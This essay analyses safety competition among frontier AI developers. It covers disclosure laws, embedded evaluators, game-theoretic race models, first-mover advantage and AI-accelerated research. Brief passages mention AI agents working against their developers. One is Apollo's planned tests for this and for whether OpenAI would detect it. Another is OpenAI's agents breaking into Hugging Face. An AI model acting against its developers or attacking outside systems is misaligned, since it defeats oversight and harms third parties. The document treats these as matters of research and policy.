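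American officials see more than the public does, and they have acted on it. According to the index, the Commerce Department ordered Claude Fable 5 suspended within days of its release in June, citing national security. But *AISN #79* reports that the White House has kept its framework for evaluating frontier models private (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Buyers and rivals can see that officials stopped a model, but not how it did on the tests. The framework is also about capabilities, and a model can be alarmingly capable even if its developer took every precaution.

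### What the state laws add

Three American states have passed laws requiring developers to disclose some of what they used to disclose by choice. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework describing how they will assess and limit severe risks. It also requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois went further in July with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of these companies starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026),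 by the law firm Morrison Foerster, identifies it as the first state law to require such audits.

Outsiders can hold a company to its published framework, but the framework doesn't show whether the company followed it. An auditor can check that, and so can an employee who no longer fears losing a job for speaking up. Both checks depend on how specific the promises are, because a company that promises to "take appropriate measures" will pass almost any audit. The Future of Life Institute found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and don't make clear who can stop a release.

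OpenAI's security team knew of the Medicare breach at least 29 days before the company told Australia. If the breach had counted as a critical incident, New York would have required a report within three days of its discovery, and California within 15. Neither deadline would have applied until the company's review found the breach, and the report would have gone to state officials in America instead of the victim.

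The fines are small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that New York's law covers. Developers probably worry more about the publicity from a proven violation, particularly if they are about to sell shares.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an independent safety assessor with ongoing, employee-like access inside an AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called using such evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to admitting them whether or not its rivals did.

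Six METR employees have since moved into Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers and some, such as details of training and computing power, would help competitors. Evaluators can examine the secret material and publish their conclusions, so outsiders need to trust the evaluator instead of the company. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. However, Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

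OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce) on November 16, and these are closer to a set of defined projects. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), describes the terms. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will check whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether hard testing can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

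Apollo's terms give a good idea of what the public will learn. OpenAI can remove confidential material from Apollo's report, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the cuts weaken the report. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These terms give outsiders much more than they had a year ago, but less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised on September 12. Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI is quietly retreating from that pledge.

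Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, are at an earlier stage. In September they signed the White House Accord, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, and agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. An auditor needn't have the continuing access that an evaluator has. The agreement is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

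These evaluators may not be fully independent of the industry. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would bar people with ties like these from auditing a company. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, describes a wider distrust of evaluators who share investors and funders with the industry. Anthropic's criteria say that an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company, but social ties are harder to rule out.

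Wijk and Cotra's account of the Hugging Face attack is some evidence in METR's favor, since it embarrassed a developer that could have denied METR access. But that developer was OpenAI, not Anthropic, where METR now has desks. Gyges's other complaints seem stronger. Six people can't follow everything that happens at a company the size of Anthropic, and Anthropic can withdraw their access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Expelling the evaluators would at least be public, which gives them a little leverage.

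Congress could remove that weakness. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals from this autumn. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would rely on independent verification organizations. None of the three is law, and most of SAFE's measures wouldn't apply until 18 months after it passed. Amodei also wants legislation to cover embedded evaluators (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

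For now, the industry fairly closely matches the condition that outsiders can't verify safety. Before a release, buyers and rivals still have to rely mainly on the developer's word, and they can make most of their own measurements only afterward. The embedded evaluators are the best evidence that the condition doesn't hold, but they work at only two companies and have barely started.

### Knowing a rival's strength and knowing its care

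Models of AI races reach different conclusions about whether everyone is safer when rivals know more about each other. Part of the reason is that knowing about a rival can mean knowing how capable it is or how careful it is.

The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues is about capability. It keeps the payoffs of the 2013 model but has two states instead of many teams, and it makes room for luck. Each state's score is still its capability minus its safety, c − s. A state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability

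1 / (1 + exp(−md)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62% of the time if m is 5 and 99% of the time if m is 50. If m is infinite the higher score always wins, as in the 2013 model.

Suppose first that the two states know they are equally capable. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning is worth se more than losing, as before, so the expected gain is se × mε/4. The expected loss is ε/2, because the state wins half the time and its own safety matters only when it wins. The gain and loss are equal at s = 2/(me). If that number is above 1, both states choose full safety. With m = 10 and enmity e = 1, each state's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%.

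If the states know instead that one leads by 0.4 in capability, the same equations give a risk of 65%. With a lead of 0.8, the risk is 35%, because the leader can be careful and still probably win. The risk also depends on luck. At m = 2, even equal rivals take full precautions, because cutting corners does so little to improve their chances of winning.

States that know only their own strength can't tell whether they are level or far apart, so they react less sharply in either direction. Openness about capability is riskier only in very decisive races, such as the one in the 2013 model. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster. These are more dangerous, partly because the weaker side neglects safety more and partly because each side relies on the other's precautions. They seem closer to frontier AI, where a developer's agents could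 break into a hospital's computer systems even if the developer doesn't win the race.

Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capability makes restraint harder. This is consistent with the result for the race between states because capability plays a different role in each model. In the race between states, capability is fixed from the start, and each side chooses its safety once and cannot respond to the other. Learning a rival's capability therefore reveals only how tempting it is to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint means not building capability too fast, so a firm that sees its rival's capability can tell whether the rival is holding back and respond if it isn't.

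Neither result concerns knowledge of a rival's safety, which enters Askell and colleagues' inequality as p, one company's estimate of the chance that the other will be careful. In the version with liability, a company does better by testing if p is above one half. A company that starts at 0.4 will skip its tests, but would run them if it had proof that its rival was testing. Likewise, a company that starts at 0.6 will skip its tests if it discovers that its rival has skipped.

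An outside evaluator can report on a company's safety work without disclosing how capable its models are. METR, for example, could confirm that Anthropic ran the tests it promised without revealing how strong Anthropic's unreleased models are, so rivals wouldn't learn that they were level with Anthropic or behind. A promise to slow the growth of capabilities is harder to check this way, because someone has to measure the capabilities. But the evaluator could keep the figures private and tell rivals only whether the company had stayed within the limit.

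## How much does being first pay?

Skipping a safety test gains a company time, and what the time is worth depends on what the company can win with it. People who say that AI rewards whoever is first may have any of three prizes in mind:

- a temporary sales lead, while a company sells something that no rival can match yet;
- a lasting market position, if customers who came for the early release stay after rivals have caught up;
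- a decisive lead, if a company's AI speeds up its own research so much that rivals never catch up. AI systems helping to build their more capable successors is called recursive self-improvement.

Being first is worth far more if the advantage lasts. Suppose a company earns an extra $100 million a month while its model has no equal, and skipping tests gives it two such months, worth $200 million. If the early release also wins customers who bring in $20 million a month for the next five years, that adds $1.2 billion. With a decisive lead, the company might take most of the market for good. A company willing to give up $200 million to finish its tests might still skip them if most of the market were at stake.

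The 2013 race model contains only a decisive lead, so a lasting market position needs a different model.

### A model of early release

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two identical companies that each have a new AI product. Each company can release its product now, or test it for one period and then decide whether to release it. A product is unsafe with probability λ. Releasing an unsafe product immediately causes a catastrophe that costs society D, of which the company pays L in liability. The company then withdraws the product, so the harm lasts one period. A safe product earns 1 per period for a company that has the market to itself.

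The test never fails a safe product, and it catches an unsafe one with probability β. The two products may share flaws, since AI companies build their models in similar ways. The variable ρ measures how closely their risks are linked, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (both products are safe or both are unsafe).

If both companies release at the same time, they split the profits and the liability equally. If only one releases early and both sell in the second period, the early one has a first-mover advantage and keeps a share k of the market, which is more than half. δ is the weight the companies give to second-period money.

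Having the market to itself in the first period brings a company, on average,

E<sub>s</sub> = (1 − λ) − λL.

Choi and colleagues focus on cases where this is negative. If it were positive, the companies would want to release early even if they could agree to wait, so competition wouldn't be the cause of early release.

A company might accept a loss in the first period to gain market share in the second. If its rival waits, releasing early raises its later share from one half to k. If its rival releases early, joining in raises its share from 1 − k to one half. The gain is k − ½ in both cases, but it matters only if both products turn out to be safe, since otherwise there is no contest. Choi and colleagues call this the gain from pre-emptive entry:

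E<sub>p</sub> = δ × [(1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ)] × (k − ½),

where the square brackets contain the probability that both products are safe.

If the test is perfect (β = 1), the companies learn nothing from releasing early that they wouldn't learn from the test, so their combined earnings are highest if both wait. But whether they wait depends on how E<sub>p</sub> compares with the expected first-period loss, |E<sub>s</sub>|.

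- If E<sub>p</sub> is larger than |E<sub>s</sub>|, each company releases early whatever the other does. This is a race to the bottom.
- If E<sub>p</sub> is between half of |E<sub>s</sub>| and all of it, each company releases early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call the result a race driven by fear of missing out.
- If E<sub>p</sub> is less than half of |E<sub>s</sub>|, both wait.

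The half appears because two companies that release together split the expected loss, which makes recklessness cheaper in company.

For example, suppose a safe product earns $1 billion per period for a company without competition, and an unsafe one costs its maker $5 billion. Each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, ρ is 0.5, and the two periods count equally. A company that releases alone in the first period loses $200 million on average, and the chance that both products are safe is 72%. The table shows what one company earns over both periods, in millions of dollars.

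| Share the early company keeps | Both release early | It alone releases early | It waits, rival releases early | Both wait | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 340 | 312 | 368 | 440 | Both wait |
| 70% | 340 | 384 | 296 | 440 | Both wait or both release early |
| 80% | 340 | 456 | 224 | 440 | Both release early |

At 80%, a company gains 72% of $300 million, or $216 million, by releasing early, which is more than the $200 million loss. Each company therefore does better by releasing early, whether its rival waits ($456 million instead of $440 million) or not ($340 million instead of $224 million). This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both release early and each ends up $100 million poorer than if both had waited. At 70%, it becomes an assurance game, and a company will wait if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to wait too.

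Shared flaws make the race more likely because a company whose product is safe is then more likely to face a rival whose product is also safe, which is when a head start is valuable. If the risks in the 80% row were unrelated, the chance that both products were safe would drop from 72% to 64%, and the gain would fall to $192 million, slightly less than the loss. The companies could then trust each other to wait.

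### What liability can and can't fix

A company that doesn't pay for all the harm it causes is too eager to release. But it also ignores the benefit to customers beyond what they pay, which makes it too reluctant. For a single company without a rival, Choi and colleagues show that the two errors cancel when

L = D / (1 + C),

where C is the customers' benefit for each dollar of the company's profit. If customers gain as much as the company earns, it should pay half the harm.

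In the example, suppose that C is 1 and a catastrophe costs society $10 billion. The right liability is then $5 billion, which the companies already face. In the 80% row they still race, and society is $400 million worse off than if both had waited. Liability at this level gives the companies the right goals as a pair, but each still wants to take market share from the other. Liability has to exceed about $6.2 billion before waiting is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the test were imperfect, liability that high could also keep products that were worth the risk off the market.

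If the companies pay only a tenth of the harm, or $1 billion, releasing early earns $600 million on average in the first period, so even a company without rivals would skip the test. That recklessness isn't a race to the bottom, because it doesn't depend on competition. First-mover advantage therefore does the most harm when liability is high enough to make a company without rivals act carefully but too low to make two rivals do so. Developers seldom pay much for harm to third parties, so some carelessness about it would probably remain even if being first brought no reward.

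### When companies wait too long

Competition can also make companies too slow. If the safety test is poor and their products have the same flaws, each company would like the other to go first and find out whether the technology is safe.

Suppose the test catches three-quarters of unsafe products, the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, the risk is 25%, and an early company keeps only 60% of the market. The other numbers stay the same. Each company earns $125 million on average if both release early, and $102 million if both wait. But if only one releases early, it loses $50 million, while its rival learns from that release whether its own product is safe and earns $300 million. So both wait even though they would earn more by releasing together, an outcome Choi and colleagues call insufficient entry.

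When risk and first-mover advantage vary together, there are three regimes. With liability equal to one period's profit, both periods equally important and k at 80%, a race to the bottom can occur when the risk is between 50% and about 62%. Between about 62% and 73%, the typical problem is too little entry. Above about 73%, the risk is so high that nobody releases early whether the companies compete or cooperate, so competition causes no distortion. Whether a race or too little entry arises in the two lower bands depends on the quality of the test and how similar the products are. Fear of missing out widens the range in which companies race, and can cause a race even where too little entry is the typical problem.

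The model depends heavily on the company being able to withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm. If it can't, nobody benefits from learning through release that the product is unsafe, and waiting looks better for society than it does in the numbers above. Companies in the model also choose only when to release, not how much to spend on safety. Because harm in the model starts with release, it doesn't cover accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, where the main cause was a prototype that OpenAI was using internally.

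### Do early customers stay?

In the example, the companies can end up racing only if an early release keeps more than about 64% of the market against an equally safe rival. Choi and colleagues don't estimate k from sales data, but they give reasons it might be high. Users' prompts and corrections help a company improve its model. An AI agent that has learned a customer's habits and become part of its daily work is expensive to replace. Training costs are also rising so fast that a market of a given size can support fewer companies over time.

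They also cite work by Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the advantage from user data is weaker when rivals can get similar data or when more data soon stops improving a model much. An essay in Lawfare goes further and disputes that there is a race to be won. It argues that rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer AI advances, and that AI products have few network effects, meaning that they don't become much more useful just because other people use them. Social networks have kept their users largely through such effects, but a chatbot is about as useful to someone even if all their friends use a different one.

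Technical leads have been temporary. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts by a pseudonymous writer, tracks AI companies' progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and the company dominated the frontier for a while. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, but the company then caught up with OpenAI and took the lead. OpenAI's advantage from moving first lasted perhaps a year or more.

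Google caught up with OpenAI in a single release. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in late September, after Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a new proprietary model above its lighter Flash class. Google at first offered Argon only to selected users, at half price. At that price, an average test task cost $1.99 on Argon, compared with $3.26 on Astra, but it would cost $3.98 at Argon's full price.

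A discount like this is hard to interpret. Google may have cut the price because customers readily switch to the cheapest good model, which would mean a low k. Or customers may have been reluctant to leave and Google had to pay them to switch, which would mean a high k. To tell which, we would need to know whether customers who came for the discount left when it ended, and how many of OpenAI's customers never moved.

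In the same comparison, OpenAI's own GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point below Astra and cost less than a quarter as much per task. Customers who don't need the best model can therefore save a lot by using one that is nearly as good, which limits what a company can charge for a small lead.

Open-weight models add to this pressure because customers can run them without paying the developer. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese one when commercial models refused to help it investigate the July attack, so at least some customers can switch within days when they have to. Choi and colleagues recommend public support for such models as a way to reduce first-mover advantage. But if many companies build on the same few open models, their products will share more flaws, which makes a race more likely in this model.

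A company can lead in capability without leading in sales, and customers may stay with a company that has fallen behind. But the lead in capability changes hands quickly, which suggests that a few weeks' head start doesn't secure the market. A typical early release can probably win only a temporary sales lead, unless it comes just as large customers are choosing whose agents to build their work around.

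### Could self-improvement make a lead permanent?

Recursive self-improvement could change this, but not simply by making everyone faster. If two companies are on the same path and one is three months ahead, the follower reaches each level of capability three months after the leader, and then gets the same help from its AI as the leader got. The gap stays at three months however fast they go, but the faster they go, the more progress those three months represent. At 10 points of progress a year, the leader is 2.5 points ahead, and at 20 it is 5 points ahead.

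The gap will also grow in months only if the leader has something that the follower won't have when it reaches the same level, such as more chips or better research ideas that stay secret. The follower may even get help sooner than the leader did, by using the leader's public models to write code. To prevent this, the leader could keep its best model for itself.

The evidence that AI is speeding up research is strongest for Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week investigation in which METR staff examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. They found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.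 But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models.

That range makes a big difference to how long a lead might last. If Anthropic doubled its pace while its rivals continued at the old one, it would gain six months of progress on them in six months. At 1.1 times the old pace, it would gain less than three weeks, and at 2.9 times, more than eleven months.

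Anthropic's safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already passed this threshold, though Anthropic has said only that it "may imminently meet" it. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic sped up because it belatedly got the boost that OpenAI got in 2024 from training reasoning models on a large scale. If so, the speed-up helped Anthropic catch up and is not evidence that a leader can use AI to pull away.

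Google DeepMind's statements are harder to reconcile. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress and attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the safety report also shows that AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions. Yet in an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities.

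Both statements could be true. AI can do much of the work behind each new model without speeding up progress, if progress is also getting harder and would otherwise have slowed. Kavukcuoglu may have been describing newer models than the report covered, since Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and mid-November. But he gave no measurement, and he was speaking in an interview about the company's success. The October finding is better evidence, and it suggests that a company's lead doesn't grow just because AI writes most of its code.

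OpenAI's data appear to show a much sharper change. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's released models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

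This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast, because loss doesn't reflect the later reinforcement learning that taught models to reason. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Broader measures of capability also don't show the same sudden break in 2026. METR's tentative explanation for the gap between loss and capability is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

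The early part of the record also makes the recent decline in loss look steeper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI most likely failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026 and then applied two years of human research all at once. On this account, loss is falling fast because OpenAI is catching up on delayed improvements, and the decline should slow once it has caught up. The published curve fits this explanation about as well as it fits self-improvement, and data from a few more models should help decide between them.

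The evidence at Anthropic points to a real but uncertain speed-up, Google found none, and OpenAI's apparent speed-up has a plausible ordinary explanation. None of this evidence shows a leader pulling away from its rivals, and Google caught up during the months when Anthropic was supposedly moving fastest. The industry therefore only partly matches the condition of concentrated rewards. The sales lead is real but short, a lasting position is possible but unproven, and no decisive lead has appeared. But a company may cut tests for a prize it merely expects, and a small chance of a decisive lead could outweigh all its expected earnings from ordinary sales.

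If leads were becoming permanent, rivals would take longer and longer to match new capabilities over several generations of models. Months are a better measure of this delay than benchmark points, because faster progress widens the gap in points even when followers stay the same number of months behind. Customers would also stay with the first company even after a rival offered an equal model for less. Self-improvement would be the likely cause if one company kept accelerating while others with similar computing power and AI tools did not.

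METR would need the kind of access it had at Anthropic to check this at OpenAI and Google. Loss curves could also help, and Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Companies process text differently and train on different data, so their absolute loss values are hard to compare, but a curve that kept steepening at only one company would be a warning that it was pulling ahead. If the leader stopped selling its best model and used it only for research, public models might stay close in capability while the real gap grew.

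## How many rivals are there, and does the number matter?

The frontier has two, six, or at least ten members, depending on how far behind the leader a company can be and still count as a rival. The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a measure of that gap. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the index, found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-point gap equals about six months. The table shows how many months each company's best released model is behind the leader at that rate, based on Epoch's data of September 1, 2026.

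| Company | Country | Best score | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | United States | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot AI | China | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google | United States | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | China | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | United States | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | China | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | United States | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Z.ai | China | 152.0 | 9.0 |
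| Thinking Machines | United States | 150.2 | 10.6 |

Two companies were practically level at the front, six were within half a year of it, and ten were within a year. Four of the ten were Chinese. Most of these scores could be off by two or three points either way, so nobody can say with confidence which of the six companies from Moonshot to Meta was ahead. Epoch's data include no models from ByteDance, Tencent or Xiaomi, so there may be more than ten companies within a year of the front.

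The group at the front has changed twice since then. On October 23, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, so three companies were within three points of each other. Google's best model in early September had scored 157, so the company made almost eight months of ordinary progress in about one month. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 according to Epoch's newsletter of November 11. That was five points above the previous best, or about four months of progress. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later, so the lead was too short to give Anthropic time for extra tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names these as the two models at the top of the index.

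Users' votes rank the models differently from benchmarks. On the website Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a summary of Arena's ranking for November 16 to 22 by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Google models in the first three places, a Meta model fourth, Claude Fable 5.2 seventh and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, 22nd. These votes measure taste more than ability, and the gaps are small. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would choose Google's best model over Kimi K3 only about 56% of the time. The competition for ordinary users is therefore closer than the benchmark scores suggest, and includes more companies.

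### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated it was about eight months behind. Epoch's scores show a similar gap, since OpenAI had passed DeepSeek's April score the previous August. But by the same method, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only a little over four months behind when it came out in July, so estimates of China's lag depend a lot on which Chinese company is measured.

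There are many rivals, and new ones keep arriving. Xiaomi, which makes phones and over a hundred other products, released its first models in 2025. Within a year they accounted for almost a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Gul. Meituan, a food-delivery company, joined in June 2026 with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips, and was in OpenRouter's top three by the end of the month. As Gul points out, China wouldn't drop out of the race if one or two of its companies failed. And because new developers keep appearing, an agreement with today's leading Chinese developers might not cover next year's.

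Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the number of people who can modify a powerful model far exceeds the number of companies that can train one. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, since January. (At 14 points a year, eight points would be nearly seven months, so the conversion is rough.) The delay seems longer for hacking. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading open-weight model, from Z.ai, scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the index, about what the best closed models had scored six or seven months earlier.

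The industry therefore clearly matches the condition of several rivals close together. Whether the number itself makes companies less careful is much less certain.

### A model in which two rivals are the worst number

In the 2013 race model, extra teams usually raise the risk. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds instead that a single developer is safe, a second creates the danger, and further rivals reduce it, at least when everyone fears a catastrophe more than they want to win.

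In Polborn's model, N companies each develop a version of the same technology and choose how loosely to restrict it. An AI company, for example, might choose how much its systems may do without human approval. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but if any company loosens them past a threshold that nobody knows in advance, a catastrophe hits them all. The risk therefore depends only on the company with the loosest restrictions.

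If there is no catastrophe, company i wins with probability

xᵢ<sup>α</sup> / (x₁<sup>α</sup> + x₂<sup>α</sup> + … + x<sub>N</sub><sup>α</sup>),

which can also stand for its share of the market. The variable α measures how decisive an edge is. When α is 1, a company with twice the strength of its only rival wins two times in three. When α is very large, the strongest company almost always wins. Winning is worth π, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe costs each company 1, so π is the size of the prize compared with the loss from catastrophe.

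A company with tighter restrictions than its loosest rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, because that rival alone determines the risk. It does better by loosening its restrictions to match the rival's. In any equilibrium in which companies don't choose at random, they therefore all have the same restrictions, even if some care much more about safety than others.

Everyone dropping all restrictions is always one such equilibrium, since a single company's restraint would then achieve nothing. We can test whether companies can also settle on something safer by starting N of them with equal restrictions and having one loosen by 1%. With α at 1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 50.25% if it has one rival, but only from 20% to 20.16% if it has four. A small edge is less likely to decide the outcome when a company has more rivals.

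The extra risk costs the company 1 if there is a catastrophe, plus the prize it could have expected to win, which is π/N. The prize part shrinks as rivals are added, but the 1 doesn't, because a catastrophe is just as bad for a company however many others suffer it too. The safer equilibrium can hold only if

α × (N − 1)π / [N(N + π)] ≤ h,

where h is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls when restrictions loosen by 1%. The fraction on the left, (N − 1)π / [N(N + π)], is the pull toward recklessness. For a single developer it is zero.

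Polborn converts the pull into a probability using an example in which the risk of catastrophe rises in proportion to x. The table shows the pull and the resulting risk in the safest equilibrium when α = 1.

| Rivals | Pull when π = 0.5 | Risk when π = 0.5 | Pull when π = 2 | Risk when π = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.100 | 9.1% | 0.250 | 20.0% |
| 3 | 0.095 | 8.7% | 0.267 | 21.1% |
| 5 | 0.073 | 6.8% | 0.229 | 18.6% |
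| 10 | 0.043 | 4.1% | 0.150 | 13.0% |

When π is 0.5, two is the worst number of companies. Adding a third lowers each company's gain from loosening by 11% but its loss from a catastrophe by only 7%, so each becomes more careful. When π is 2, three is the worst number. The expected prize is now half of what a company with one rival has to lose, so adding a third company cuts the loss by 17%. The gain still falls by 11%, so each company becomes more reckless.

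Two and three rivals are equally bad when π is 1. Three is the worst number when π is between 1 and 5, and four is the worst when π is between 5 and 11. If the prize is enormous compared with the loss, more rivals mean more danger over a wide range, as in the 2013 model.

Polborn regards a π below 1 as a mild assumption. At π = 1, a company would be indifferent between losing safely and a coin toss between victory and catastrophe, and almost nobody would toss that coin if the catastrophe were human extinction. But Polborn also applies the model to lesser disasters, for which π could easily be higher. For example, a company worth $500 billion might be worth $2 trillion if it won and nothing if an accident led governments to shut down the industry. The prize would be $1.5 trillion and the loss $500 billion, so π would be 3, and three would be the worst number of rivals.

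### Why the two models disagree

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a team with many rivals, which is unlikely to win, has little to fear from its own carelessness. In Polborn's model, a company's carelessness can destroy it whether or not it was going to win, so it keeps most of its reason to be careful as the number of rivals grows.

The models also differ on how much a team gains from a small cut in safety. In the 2013 model with no information about capabilities, the cut raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals there are, while the penalty for recklessness shrinks as rivals are added. In Polborn's model, the gain shrinks as companies are added, and it shrinks faster than the penalty provided π is below 1.

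Polborn's assumption about the source of danger fits today's industry better. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though OpenAI hadn't won the race. The 2013 assumption would fit a race that ended with one company's AI improving itself until no rival could catch up, because the losers' systems might then hardly matter. Polborn's account of winning also seems more realistic for now, since AI companies share a market and a slightly better model doesn't take all of it.

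But Polborn goes too far in treating the least careful company as the only source of risk, because any developer can have an accident of its own. If each company had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total risk would be about 4% with two companies, 10% with five and 18% with ten, even if none of them became less careful. If all their models shared the same flaw and so failed together, the risk would stay at 2%. Real models probably share some flaws but not all, so having more companies adds some risk that Polborn's model leaves out.

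Another limit of the formula is that it tests only whether a small step is worthwhile. When an edge is very decisive and there are many rivals, a large step can be worthwhile even though a small one isn't, in which case the formula understates the risk.

More importantly, the pull depends only on the company with the highest π, the one most eager to win. The table's figures hold only if new rivals are no more eager than the existing ones. If a third company with a π of 2 joins two companies with a π of 0.5, the risk rises from 9% to 21%, because the newcomer loosens its restrictions and the others follow. A new rival's eagerness can therefore matter much more than the number of companies already in the race.

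The risk also depends more on how decisive a small edge is than on the number of rivals. With two rivals and π at 0.5, increasing α from 1 to 3 raises the risk from 9% to 23%, and an α of 10 raises it to 50%. Going from two rivals to five lowers the risk only from 9% to 7%. The tie at the top of the index therefore seems to deserve more worry than the eight companies behind it, unless one of the eight is unusually reckless and close enough to make the leaders respond.

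### Is it harder for more companies to hold back?

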